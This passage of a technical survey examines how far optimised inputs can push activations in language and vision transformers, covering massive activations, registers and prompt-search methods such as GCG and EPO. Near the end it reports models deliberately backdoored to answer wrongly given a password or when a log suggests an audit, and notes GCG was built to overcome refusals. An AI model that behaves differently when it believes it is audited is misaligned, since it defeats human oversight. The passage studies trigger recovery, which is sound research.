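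A tanh does not greatly lower the highest possible pre-activation of a neuron that reads the block's input. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, this maximum is the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights, $\sum_i |w_i|$. For a weight vector of length 1 with 4,096 normally distributed entries, that is about 51, compared with 64 under RMSNorm. Unlike RMSNorm, the tanh keeps information about the length of the state, at least until its outputs are close to 1 or $-1$.

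### Gates on attention

An attention gate multiplies a head's output $o$ by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$o' = \sigma(Wn) \odot o.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $n$ is the state of the token that the head is updating. The gate lets a head contribute almost nothing when it has retrieved nothing useful. Heads without a gate rely on attention sinks to do this, and massive activations help to create those sinks, so adding a gate makes both largely unnecessary.

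The gate has to depend on the context for this to work. The maximum was 1,797 to 1,922 with constant gates, 1,755 with gates that depended only on the token's position, and 1,966 with gates that depended only on its original embedding. These are about half the baseline's maximum but far above the 186 to 202 with context-dependent gates for each head or channel.

The effect also depends on the recipe. In Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter models, the same kind of gate lowered the maximum only from 6,000 to 2,800. Among released models, Qwen3-Next, which has attention gates, shows no massive activations, and neither does GPT-OSS, which instead has a learned sink in each head. Owen and colleagues tried the related approach of giving each head an extra learned key and value. This greatly reduced the extremes in GPT-2 but left their 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a maximum of 1,512,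 slightly above the baseline's 1,416.

### Models that mix linear and full attention

Linear attention replaces softmax with a table of fixed size that the model updates at each token. If the key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ are rows of numbers, the basic form is

$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t S_t,$$

where $F_t$ determines how much of the old table $S_{t-1}$ survives. The output $y_t$ is a weighted sum of values, so the limit on softmax averages doesn't apply. If nothing faded, 1,000 identical tokens would contribute 1,000 times as much as one. Fading and later normalisation usually limit this growth.

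Qiu and colleagues measured a maximum of 6,000 in the ordinary transformer, 1,800 in a hybrid with one full-attention layer for every three linear ones, and 510 in a model with only linear attention. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that the gains after normalisation are around 2 in linear-attention models and often around 100 in softmax models. With 4,096 coordinates, a coordinate of the block's input can reach 128 if the gain is 2 and 6,400 if it is 100.

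Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, examined where extreme activations occur in models that combine linear and full attention. In models with one full-attention layer in every twelve, the sink token's largest activation peaked immediately before a full-attention layer in at least 99% of cases, compared with 9% expected for a random location. In models with more frequent full attention, the values also stayed high between these layers, approaching the long plateau of an ordinary transformer.

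Training experiments support a causal link between full attention and the peak. Su and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters and a single full-attention layer at position 4, 12 or 20. The peak moved with the layer, although it was weak at position 4. In a larger model, they followed one coordinate step by step. The layer before full attention wrote a large value to a token, and the full-attention layer used that token as a sink and then largely cancelled the value. Adding an output gate to full attention shrank the peak without removing it.

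The pattern recurs in 12 released models, but its size varies widely. Between full-attention layers, the largest activation at the sink token averaged 14 to 24 in four Qwen3.5 models, which have attention gates, and 245 to 413 in three Nemotron-H models. These are averages over layers and texts, so individual peaks are higher.

Even brief peaks can matter to a model's performance. In six hybrids, Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest coordinates to zero at each full-attention input. Average accuracy on ten tests fell from 51.6% to 29.4%, while zeroing four random coordinates in two of the models had little effect. Substantial losses remained when they held the normalisation's divisor at its usual value, which kept the other coordinates from growing after normalisation, so the models evidently depended on the large coordinates themselves.

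### Why a smaller maximum does not mean less control

Rescaling a transformer's weights can shrink every residual activation without changing what the model does. In a pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm, multiplying the embeddings and the output matrix of every block by 0.1 makes every state in the residual stream a tenth as long. RMSNorm removes the factor, so each block receives the same input and the predictions stay the same, provided the tiny constant in RMSNorm remains negligible. A maximum activation of 3,818 would become 382, but each prompt would still have the same influence on the output.

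Owen and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly rescales the weights during training to keep their spread near a target. The largest activation in their Llama model fell from 1,416 to 235, but the median also fell, from 0.8 to 0.2. The maximum therefore dropped only from about 1,800 times the median to about 1,200 times.

The maxima in these training experiments also come from ordinary text, and none of the studies searched for a prompt that would exceed them. A design could lower the values that ordinary text produces while barely narrowing the range that other inputs can reach.

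Removing massive activations might even give the input more control. If a gated model no longer needs a nearly constant state at the first token, that state could vary more with the first word. These studies did not measure how much it varied.

Designs also differ in which inputs trigger the extremes. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the text began with the special start token, whereas almost any first token triggers them in Llama 2. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B, they also appeared at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". Setting these activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.9 to 172 in the 4B model, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12B model. Researchers therefore have to measure the reachable range and its consequences for each model, even within one family.

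## Vision transformers: image inputs with transformer internals

A vision transformer takes continuous pixels as input, like a convolutional network, and processes them with layer normalisation and softmax attention, like a language model. If either operation prevented inputs from strongly activating units, activation maximization should work poorly in vision transformers too.

### From pixels to tokens

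*Vision Transformer Visualization* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard design, which cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A set of 768 learned filters, each as large as a patch, turns every patch into a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds a class token, whose final state determines the predicted label, then adds a position vector to each token. The blocks are pre-norm, so LayerNorm first acts inside the first block, on a copy of the resulting vectors. With 768 coordinates, each normalised vector has length 27.7 before the gain, so no coordinate can exceed 27.7.

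Pixels let a user scale part of the input by raising the contrast of a patch. If $x$ holds the patch's pixel values, $E$ the filters and $e$ the position vector, then multiplying the pixel values by $t$ gives the token

$$z = tEx + e.$$

Suppose that $Ex$ and $e$ both have length 10 and are perpendicular. If we ignore the mean subtraction, the normalised state's component along $Ex$ is 2.8 at a tenth of full contrast, 19.6 at full contrast and 24.8 at double contrast. Raising the contrast therefore makes the image content outweigh the position vector, but the component grows more slowly as contrast increases.

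Pixels also give much finer control over the first internal state than words do, because an embedding table offers only a list of separate points. A patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values, as many as there are entries in the vector they produce. If no filter is a linear combination of the others, the possible vectors for a patch fill a solid region of the 768-dimensional space, apart from the tiny gaps between the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. The region may still be very thin in some directions, because when filters are nearly redundant, moving far in those directions would require pixel values outside the permitted range.

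### Which units give clear images

In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied activation maximization to 38 vision transformers. Most of their examples come from ViT-B/16, a 12-block model. They started from noise and took 400 gradient steps to increase the sum of one unit's activations over all patches. To keep the images readable, they penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and at each step they randomly shifted the image, recoloured it and blurred it with noise.

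The method gave clear images for feed-forward neurons, measured just after the nonlinearity. As in convolutional networks, neurons in early blocks responded to edges and textures, and neurons in late blocks responded to whole objects. One neuron's optimised image looked like gravel. The photograph that activated this neuron most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and it was active on the pebbles but not on the lizard.

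The same method failed for queries, keys and values, producing images dominated by high-frequency patterns. It also failed for many inputs to attention layers. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that these vectors pack too many features into 768 numbers, whereas the feed-forward layer has 3,072. Normalisation can't explain the difference in results, because queries, keys, values and feed-forward neurons all begin as weighted sums of a normalised state.

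An unclear image doesn't imply a low activation either. In convolutional networks, unconstrained searches produce images that look like static but activate units strongly, and the same may have happened here. A unit that responds to several unrelated things may also give a confusing image, even at a high activation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes neurons in vision transformers as more likely to respond to unrelated things than those in convolutional networks. In every layer, its human raters found single neurons harder to interpret than directions extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits states into rarely active components.

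Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same procedure, 1,000 optimisation steps on the image's frequency components, to three convolutional networks (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and to ViT-B/16. Maximising the "ladybug" score before the softmax produced red and black spots for all four networks, although the transformer's image was more diffuse. Inside ViT-B/16, they maximised coordinates of the hidden states, summed over all tokens, and obtained stripes and dots in the first layers and more complex patterns by layer 5. They report that optimisation gets harder as models grow. ViT-B/16 has 86 million parameters, more than three times as many as the largest convolutional network, so its less distinct images could be due to its size as well as its architecture.

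### The missing ratio

Neither study reports how high the activations went, so neither gives a ratio to compare with the 1.79 of CaffeNet's goldfish unit. Ghiasi and colleagues show each optimised image next to the photographs that activate the same unit most, so they could have calculated the ratio by recording just two activation values per unit.

But their objective would complicate such a comparison because it sums over patches. An image covered in gravel can score higher than a photograph with a gravel road even if none of its patches exceeds the photograph's best one. Testing the range claim for an internal state at one token would require comparing the highest single-patch value in each image.

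Adversarial examples provide only indirect evidence. Zhu and Cangelosi also raised the score of a wrong class by making small changes to a photograph. They allowed changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value for ResNet50V2 and 0.05 for ViT-B/16, and they say the transformer needed the larger limit for comparable success. However, they show only three images and give no success rates. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues cite studies that found vision transformers more robust to such changes, but also a later comparison under fairer conditions that found no advantage.

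The perturbations for ViT-B/16 had a visible grid pattern, which Zhu and Cangelosi tentatively attribute to the patches. Patch boundaries do affect what a unit responds to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a direction in the first layer that responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies within one patch. Moving the corner a few pixels can switch the response off, so a search that shifts the image at random may underestimate the maximum activation of some units in a vision transformer. A convolutional filter that slides across the image in small steps is much less sensitive to such shifts.

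### Massive activations in image models

Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for massive activations in the large versions of three vision transformers. They found fewer than four per image in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. They found none in MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches. MAE instead had an outlier dimension, coordinate 927, which was large at every token.

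In CLIP and DINOv2, the massive values appear in fixed coordinates but at different patches in different images. Their size hardly varied across 1,000 images. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero at layer 13, where they first appear, reduced accuracy significantly, while setting them to their averages made almost no difference. As in language models, they behave like constants that the network depends on.

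Every token in a vision transformer attends to all the others, so the explanation for the first token of a text, which can attend only to itself, doesn't carry over unchanged. The image must influence the choice of patch in some other way. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) provides a clue from a closely related effect in the largest DINOv2 model. Most of the model's patch tokens had final states with a length below 100, but 2.37% had a length above 150, and these outliers were typically about ten times as long as the others. They tended to occur in uniform background areas, at patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

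A single massive activation can produce such a token. If a state has length 50 and one coordinate rises from near zero to 500, the length becomes about 502. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long states in a 12-layer model trained by the CLIP method to layer 6. The states appeared after that layer's feed-forward block, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the outlier patches.

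To test whether such neurons determine where the long state appears, Jiang and colleagues selected ten neurons from the layers before the outliers appear. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The long state moved to that patch, and by choosing several patches they could arrange the outliers in a heart shape. These edits show what causes the long states, but not that an image could put them in a chosen place.

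### What the high-norm tokens do

Darcet and colleagues think the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on single tokens. The probes identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of the time from high-norm ones. High-norm tokens were much better for classifying the whole image. On aircraft photographs, a probe identified the type of aircraft 79.1% of the time from one high-norm token and 17.1% of the time from an ordinary one.

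They then retrained the models with extra learned tokens, called *registers*, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The high-norm patches disappeared. Registers also raised the success rate of a method that locates objects without labels, from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 on one collection of photographs.

Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret the registers as constants. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations always appeared in the third of four registers. The team replaced all register states at every layer with averages over 10,000 images, which removed any information about the particular image. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in each of the four model sizes.

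The two interpretations conflict more than the results do. A probe can show that a state contains information without showing that later layers use it, and a few coordinates can stay constant while the rest vary with the image. The replacement test shows that image classification doesn't depend on the information in the registers, but other tasks might. The test also used models trained with registers, so the high-norm patches in ordinary models could have a different role. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary models depend on the outliers in some form. Silencing the neurons that produce the outliers reduced the 12-layer model's accuracy by about 20%, but moving the outliers to an extra, untrained token preserved its accuracy.

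*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the probe experiments on more models. Darcet and colleagues had seen outliers only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but the new study also found them in small models of other families. Baxevanakis and colleagues treated the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers and measured how often a probe on one token identified the ImageNet class.

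| Model | Class token or image average | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 81.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 75.8% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3, medium | 81.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 74.8% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 82.0% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 80.9% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The first three models fit the idea of global storage. Small DINOv2 has no distinct group of outliers, so its highest-norm tokens are little better than the others. Swin and PVT, which process the image at several resolutions, follow different patterns. In PVT-b2, a probe correctly predicted the position of every high-norm patch, but these patches were worse than ordinary ones for classification. High-norm states therefore don't have one fixed function across vision transformers.

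Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, propose that high-norm tokens hold texture and background. They trained sparse autoencoders on tokens from layer 8 of small DINOv2 models and removed the five most active components. Removing them from the registers lowered the cosine similarity to the original representations by 48%, compared with 0.3% for the high-norm patches. But small DINOv2 has no distinct outliers, so the high-norm tokens in this study are only the 2.37% with the largest norms. The results are therefore weak evidence about the outliers in larger models.

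Their register result also seems to conflict with the replacement test. Replacing one register with its average had almost no effect on the cosine similarity, but replacing a second one changed it drastically. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced all four registers in a model of the same size, and its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The two measures may be sensitive to different changes, because a few large coordinates can dominate a cosine similarity.

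### Pixel changes that switch massive activations on

The strongest evidence that an optimised image can control extreme activations comes from vision-language models, in which a vision encoder turns an image into tokens that a language model processes along with the text. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) tested 25 of these models on 300 ordinary images each. Ten formed massive activations at image tokens inside the language model, on 1.7% to 100% of the images depending on the model, while the other fifteen never did.

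As in text models, a step-up block writes the massive value. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the block's trigger direction from the weights. Tokens that became massive had a median cosine with this direction of 0.08 to 0.62, depending on the model, while 99% of the other tokens stayed below 0.05. If the output grows with the square of the cosine, a token at 0.62 produces about 150 times as much as one at 0.05, and perfect alignment in the model with a median of 0.08 would give about 150 times the typical massive value. Ordinary images therefore seem to leave considerable room for larger values.

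They then used the trigger direction to guide a search for small pixel changes that would create or remove a massive activation. Changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, a single brightness level, was enough in nine of the ten models. In one example, the largest activation rose from 204 to 19,628 times the median, but the model still answered "cheese" to a question about the picture. Across the models, 93 to 100% of yes/no answers stayed the same.

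Normalisation and softmax evidently did not prevent this jump. A small change in the state's direction can be enough to trigger the block, and pixels can be adjusted finely enough to produce one. The result doesn't establish the range claim for these activations. Ordinary images also produce massive values in the same ten models, and Ngnawé and colleagues were trying to switch those values on or off, not to exceed their natural maximum. The result does show that a large internal change may not be visible in a model's answers.

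The massive activation on an image token also depends on the text. When Ngnawé and colleagues blocked the affected image token's attention to the text token that carries the usual massive activation, the image token's massive activation disappeared on at least 75% of images in nine of the models, and on two of three images in the tenth. The image therefore acts through an attention sink that the language model already had.

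### Separating the architecture from the input

Convolutional networks with layer normalisation offer the reverse mixture. ConvNeXt, the best-known example, has no attention but normalises across channels at each position. Its first layer applies filters to patches of 4 × 4 pixels, and LayerNorm follows at once. If $W$ holds the filters and $b$ their biases, raising the contrast by a factor $t$ changes the first block's input to

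$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(tWx + b).$$

When the biases are small compared with $tWx$, this hardly depends on $t$. Doubling the contrast would roughly double the signal entering the first block of a ResNet without biases, but it leaves the input to ConvNeXt's first block nearly unchanged. The growth claim therefore fails for that input, even though ConvNeXt is convolutional. The range claim could still hold, as in a transformer.

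Researchers could help separate the effect of normalisation from that of attention by running the same search on a ResNet, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, then dividing each network's maximum on optimised inputs by its maximum on natural images. ConvNeXt also differs from a classic ResNet in its filters, nonlinearity and training, so the cleanest test would be to retrain one network with only the normalisation changed.

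Gradient searches produce clear images for feed-forward neurons in vision transformers, which shows that they can control a unit's activation despite normalisation and softmax. If searches over prompts raise neuron activations much less in language models, the discrete vocabulary is a more likely cause than those two operations. Language models also differ in size and training data and attend only to earlier tokens, so these are possible causes too.

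Vision-language models permit a closer comparison because the same language-model neuron can receive both images and text. An experimenter could maximise the neuron's activation once by changing pixels and once by changing words, then compare both results with its maximum on natural inputs. If the image produced a much higher activation than the text, the limit on the text search would have to come from the restricted choice of tokens or the difficulty of searching through them, not from the neuron's own block.

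## How far prompts push single neurons and directions

Optimised prompts can drive a language model's activations above anything in hundreds of millions of tokens of ordinary text. The size of the gap is harder to determine because searches over text often miss good prompts, so the highest values they find are only lower bounds on what prompts can reach.

### Why gradients work badly on words

Gradient search changes an input in small steps, which isn't possible with text because tokens are discrete. One alternative is to search over embedding vectors, which can change gradually. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applied activation maximization to BERT by adjusting its input vectors. This method can suggest what a neuron responds to, but it can't establish the range of activations that real prompts can produce, because the optimised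 vector may not correspond to any token.

One compromise is to feed the network a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually shift all the weight onto one of them. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) used this method in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* to find short phrases that activated neurons more strongly than those found by a simple search through a text collection.

The method worked much less well on BERT. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) started the search from one of the ten sentences in a large collection that most activated the neuron. One run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but other runs did not consistently recover the starting activation, even when the search could change only one word. In one case, Bäuerle and Wexler tried every word in the vocabulary at that position and found that "hands" gave the highest activation.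 The search had reduced the weight of "hands" to almost nothing early on, then ended up choosing between three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. In another case, "for" gave a high activation but the tokens with the most similar embeddings did not, so a gradient search had little slope to follow.

### Searching among real tokens

Later methods use the gradient only to make a shortlist of real tokens. The best known is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and others introduced in 2023 to find prompts that overcome a chat model's refusals. Suppose that token $i$, with embedding $e_i$, occupies some position in the prompt, and let $g$ be the gradient of the activation $a$ with respect to that embedding. Replacing token $i$ with token $j$ should then change the activation by roughly

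$$\Delta a \approx g \cdot (e_j - e_i).$$

A single backward pass gives this estimate for every vocabulary token at every position. The algorithm picks positions at random and draws replacements from the tokens with the highest estimates. It then runs the model on each new prompt and keeps the best one, so each reported activation comes from a real prompt.

The estimate assumes that the activation changes linearly with the embedding, which is often wrong for a jump between tokens. Suppose embeddings had only one coordinate, the activation were $a(e) = e^2 - 2e$, and the current token were at $e = 0$, where the slope is $-2$. The estimate predicts a gain of 2 for a token at $-1$, and the real gain is 3. It predicts a loss of 8 for a token at 4, so the shortlist would leave that token out, even though it would raise the activation by 8.

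Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, checked these estimates in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The shortlisted tokens that raised an activation were hardly more likely to rank high than low, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top ranks. They also drew replacements from the model's own next-token predictions. The gradient had ranked some of the replacements that helped near the bottom of the vocabulary, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

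### Two neurons in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this kind on Pythia-12B, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters. They extended GCG into a method called evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), which looks for a prompt $t$ that maximises

$$a(t) - \lambda H(t).$$

Here $H(t)$ is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which measures how badly the language model predicts each next token, and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency matters. EPO keeps eight prompts at once, each with a different $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. A run therefore produces prompts ranging from readable text with lower activations to gibberish with higher activations.

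Every prompt had 12 tokens, chosen at random at the start of each run. A run tested about 77,000 prompts over 300 rounds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of Pythia's, there are more than $10^{56}$ possible prompts of that length. The search often got stuck, so every 30 rounds EPO discarded all but one of its eight prompts and rebuilt the set from the remaining one.

Neuron 5 in layer 10 responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Thompson and colleagues ran the search on this neuron 60 times from different random starts, with the same model and prompt length. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. A single run could therefore have underestimated the neuron's maximum at least fourfold.

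The comparison set was the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text. Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1. At a cross-entropy of 4, the prompts found by the search exceeded the natural examples by 1 to 1.5 units, and less fluent prompts went considerably higher.

The neuron's natural maximum appears only in a chart, but it can be estimated crudely from the other numbers. One prompt with a cross-entropy of 3.48 reached 7.34, and the best prompt with a cross-entropy below 5 reached 8.6. Subtracting 1 to 1.5 from these values gives roughly 6 to 7.5 for the strongest natural examples. The highest value from any prompt, 10.2, is about 1.4 to 1.7 times that. The true ratio could be lower if a less fluent passage in the Pile gave a higher value.

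Several of the prompts that strongly activated this neuron combine phrases that writers normally use separately, such as "ie" followed by "example". Misspellings such as "exmaple" also activated it. Unusual combinations of familiar triggers can apparently push a neuron beyond its ordinary range, much as high-contrast patterns do to a convolutional filter.

The second neuron, number 1000 in layer 3, had a natural maximum of 4.6, from a passage with a cross-entropy of 4.3. The search found higher values, though Thompson and colleagues don't state them. Even the strongest prompts didn't reveal a clear meaning for this neuron, which responded to words for components, numbered list items and "depending". The search therefore exceeded the natural maximum for both neurons, but two neurons are too few to establish how large the gap between searched and natural values usually is.

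### What a fluency limit costs

Thompson and colleagues also ran the search once on each of six other neurons and listed the best prompts at different levels of perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, and it is around 40 for ordinary 12-token passages.

| Neuron | Highest activation, perplexity below 100 | Highest activation overall | Perplexity of the overall best |
|---|---|---|---|
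| Layer 2, neuron 0 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 156,520 |
| Layer 7, neuron 1 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 3,100 |
| Layer 12, neuron 2 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,559 |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 7,854 |
| Layer 22, neuron 4 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 1,666 |
| Layer 27, neuron 5 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 1,559 |

Removing the limit raised the activation by 19% to 159% in five of the neurons. The much larger jump in layer 7 depends mostly on where the limit was set, because a prompt with a perplexity of 112 reached 1.98. Each neuron had only one run, so another run could find much higher values for either column.

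A fluency limit can lower the result by excluding some prompts, which narrows the reachable range, and by making the remaining prompts harder to find. For example, a new word made of two tokens may be fluent and raise the activation. Inserting either token alone produces gibberish and may not raise the activation, so a search that changes one token at a time never reaches the complete word.

Cardoso and colleagues added fluency penalties of four strengths to GCG to test whether they would help the search by steering it away from poor local maxima. On 50 directions in Gemma's later layers, mostly ones on which GCG had done badly, stronger penalties lowered the activations across the whole set. Three people also rated how well the prompts revealed what a direction responds to, and a moderate penalty made no clear difference to their ratings. In plain GCG, prompts with higher activations tended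 to be easier to interpret, and those whose activations exceeded the natural maximum were overwhelmingly interpretable.

A user can type gibberish, so the unrestricted values are more relevant to the reachable range. The restricted values are closer to what someone might trigger by accident.

### Random directions in the residual stream

Neurons could be unusually easy to control, so Thompson and colleagues also tested arbitrary directions. They chose 50 random vectors at each of seven layers, from layer 4 to layer 28, and searched for prompts that maximised the normalised residual stream's projection onto each vector. Normalisation removed the effect of the stream's length, so a prompt could increase the projection only by changing the stream's direction.

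Some directions are easier to reach than others. The researchers compared the best of 1,024 prompts of random tokens, the best prompt in a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile, and the best prompt from EPO. To put the directions on one scale, they measured each result in standard deviations above the random prompts' mean.

Without a fluency limit, EPO reached the highest values and the random prompts the lowest. When EPO's prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6, roughly two standard deviations above the Pile's average, the scan did slightly better than EPO, though their results overlapped heavily. Thompson and colleagues applied the limit only to EPO because they took the Pile's passages to be ordinary text by definition.

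EPO tested about 77,000 prompts and nearly tied with a scan of 100 million tokens, which is a respectable result. But the near tie also suggests that EPO's restricted search missed better prompts. If the winning passages in the scan met the same fluency limit, EPO failed to find or match inputs that the limit allowed. Some of those passages may have needed more than 12 tokens of context, which EPO could not use.

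Thompson and colleagues illustrate how rare such values are with a result 7.5 standard deviations above the mean. They say that random sampling from a normal distribution would need about a trillion draws to produce a value that high, but the actual figure is closer to 30 trillion. The result is still far below the maximum possible. Pythia-12B's stream has 5,120 coordinates, so a normalised state can project to at most about 71.6 on a direction of length 1. If random prompts had a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, as randomly oriented states would, a shift of 7.5 standard deviations would be about a tenth of that maximum. Real states tend to resemble one another, so the actual shift was probably smaller.

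EPO was substantially less successful in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Measuring movement in standard deviations could explain part of the difference. If random prompts produce more varied states in the middle layers, the standard deviation there is larger, and the same movement counts for less. A few outlier dimensions that vary between prompts could increase the standard deviation in this way. The search may also be harder in the middle layers, or the reachable range may actually be narrower. Thompson and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations.

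### Learned features in Gemma

The components that sparse autoencoders extract from internal states, called features, give researchers thousands more directions to test. For a residual stream $h$, the value of feature $i$ is

$$f_i = \phi(w_i \cdot h + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned and, in the autoencoders for Gemma, $\phi$ sets values below a threshold to zero.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of activating 102 such features in Gemma 2 2B. They also extended EPO in two ways. One version has GPT-4o rewrite the current prompts every 50 rounds. The other keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and some random ones, and has a second language model fill in the rest every 15 rounds. For each prompt, they divided the highest activation at any token by the highest value recorded for that feature in a text collection. The table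 covers prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

| Source of the prompts | Mean ratio | Highest ratio | Features on which it beats the natural examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | 27.33 | 96% |
| EPO with rewriting | 3.56 | 23.10 | 95% |
| EPO with filling in | 3.79 | 27.50 | 97% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 21.16 | 69% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 2.00 | 17% |
| Natural examples | 0.85 | 35.38 | |

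In the last row, one natural example divided by the natural maximum gives 35.38, though this ratio should never exceed 1. The recorded maximum for at least one feature must be far too low, or come from a different kind of measurement. This error could inflate the mean ratios, but it matters much less for the last column, because both prompts in each comparison are divided by the same maximum. The evidence that EPO exceeds the natural examples on most features is therefore stronger than the evidence that it exceeds them threefold.

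GPT-4o received natural examples and a description of each feature, yet the prompts it wrote reached, on average, less than half the recorded maximum activation. Writing on the right topic is evidently not enough to produce an extreme activation. Some descriptions were also misleading. One did not make clear that its feature responded mostly to the number "1".

The gain depended strongly on the kind of feature. For features that fire sharply on a single word, even the best method in each group averaged only about 1.7 to 2.1 times the recorded maximum. Features that respond to many different words usually allowed larger gains, probably because they leave more combinations to try, while a single-word feature can be raised further only through context once its word is in the prompt.

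These ratios aren't comparable with the 1.79 of CaffeNet's goldfish unit, even apart from the faulty divisor, so they don't show that language models are easier to push than convolutional networks. The language-model features are computed from the residual stream before normalisation. If a prompt triples the length of the residual stream vector without changing its direction, $w_i \cdot h$ also triples, but the next block receives almost the same input as before. Graham and colleagues don't report how much of the increase came from longer states.

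Pythia's feed-forward neurons are a better match for units in a vision network because they compute their values from a normalised state. The crude estimate of 1.4 to 1.7 for the "example" neuron is close to the goldfish ratio. However, this compares a hidden neuron with an output score, and the text sample with an unrelated sample of photographs, so it suggests at most that the two gaps can be similar in size.

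Cardoso and colleagues tested 486 features from six layers of the same Gemma model, with prompts of about 10 tokens, and recorded each feature at the last token. Their method, ADAPT, builds several groups of promising prompts from the model's next-token predictions, then improves them with gradient-based and predicted replacements. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features.

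In this comparison GCG also beat EPO on 63.2% of the features, the reverse of the result in ContextBench. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to optimise six prompts independently and counted the best, while EPO's prompts tend to become variants of one another. How each search method uses its computing time can therefore affect both the ranking of the methods and the apparent maximum of a feature.

### Reachable values that searches miss

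To show that a search missed a reachable value, researchers need to know of a prompt that gives a higher one.

On some of the 486 features, GCG's final value was lower than those of several of the strongest examples from ordinary text. Those examples can have contexts much longer than 10 tokens, so a short prompt might not be able to match them. But on many of these features, ADAPT reached a value among the top natural examples with a prompt of the same length as GCG's, which shows that GCG had missed a reachable value.

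Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same prompt for each of 50 mostly difficult features. The best and worst results typically differed by 20% of the feature's natural maximum. The runs differed only in their random choices, so at least the worst result in each set is weak evidence of the model's limits. Starting from text generated by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

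The clearest failures come from models in which researchers planted triggers. Graham and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions incorrectly whenever the prompt contained a password. They then searched for prompts that raised the scores of the wrong answers. EPO recovered the one-token password "flower" in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither method recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", even though both are ordinary English phrases that do trigger the wrong answers.

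When a search changes one token at a time, finding half of such a password doesn't improve its score. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so there are some 65 billion possible two-token phrases, and the search can find the right one only by chance. This is the same problem as the flat region in the two-pixel toy network, on a much larger scale.

The choice of target can greatly affect which prompts a search finds. Graham and colleagues trained another model to answer incorrectly when a system log suggested that somebody was auditing it. Searches for prompts that produced wrong answers never found text resembling those logs. They then trained a linear probe to find an internal direction that detects the trigger, and used that direction as the target. The resulting prompts were much closer to the intended trigger and made the model answer incorrectly in nearly 100% of cases. Training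 the probe required examples of the trigger, so the method would not help someone who didn't already know what to look for. But both searches permitted the same prompts, so the earlier failure can't have been due to a limit on what prompts can do.

### Two features at once

Cardoso and colleagues briefly tried to activate two features at the same token. They rewarded balanced activation so that the search could not just maximise one feature. This worked for some pairs in which one feature responds to a particular word and the other to a broad topic. For example, a prompt containing "Stark magnet" activated both a feature for Marvel films and one for magnets.

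For other pairs, searches found no prompt that strongly activated both features at the same position. If two features each respond to only a few specific tokens, and the two sets don't overlap, no single token suits both. Each feature may reach a high value in some prompt, but there may be no prompt that produces both values in one internal state. These searches often fail, so a failed search alone doesn't prove that the combination is unreachable.

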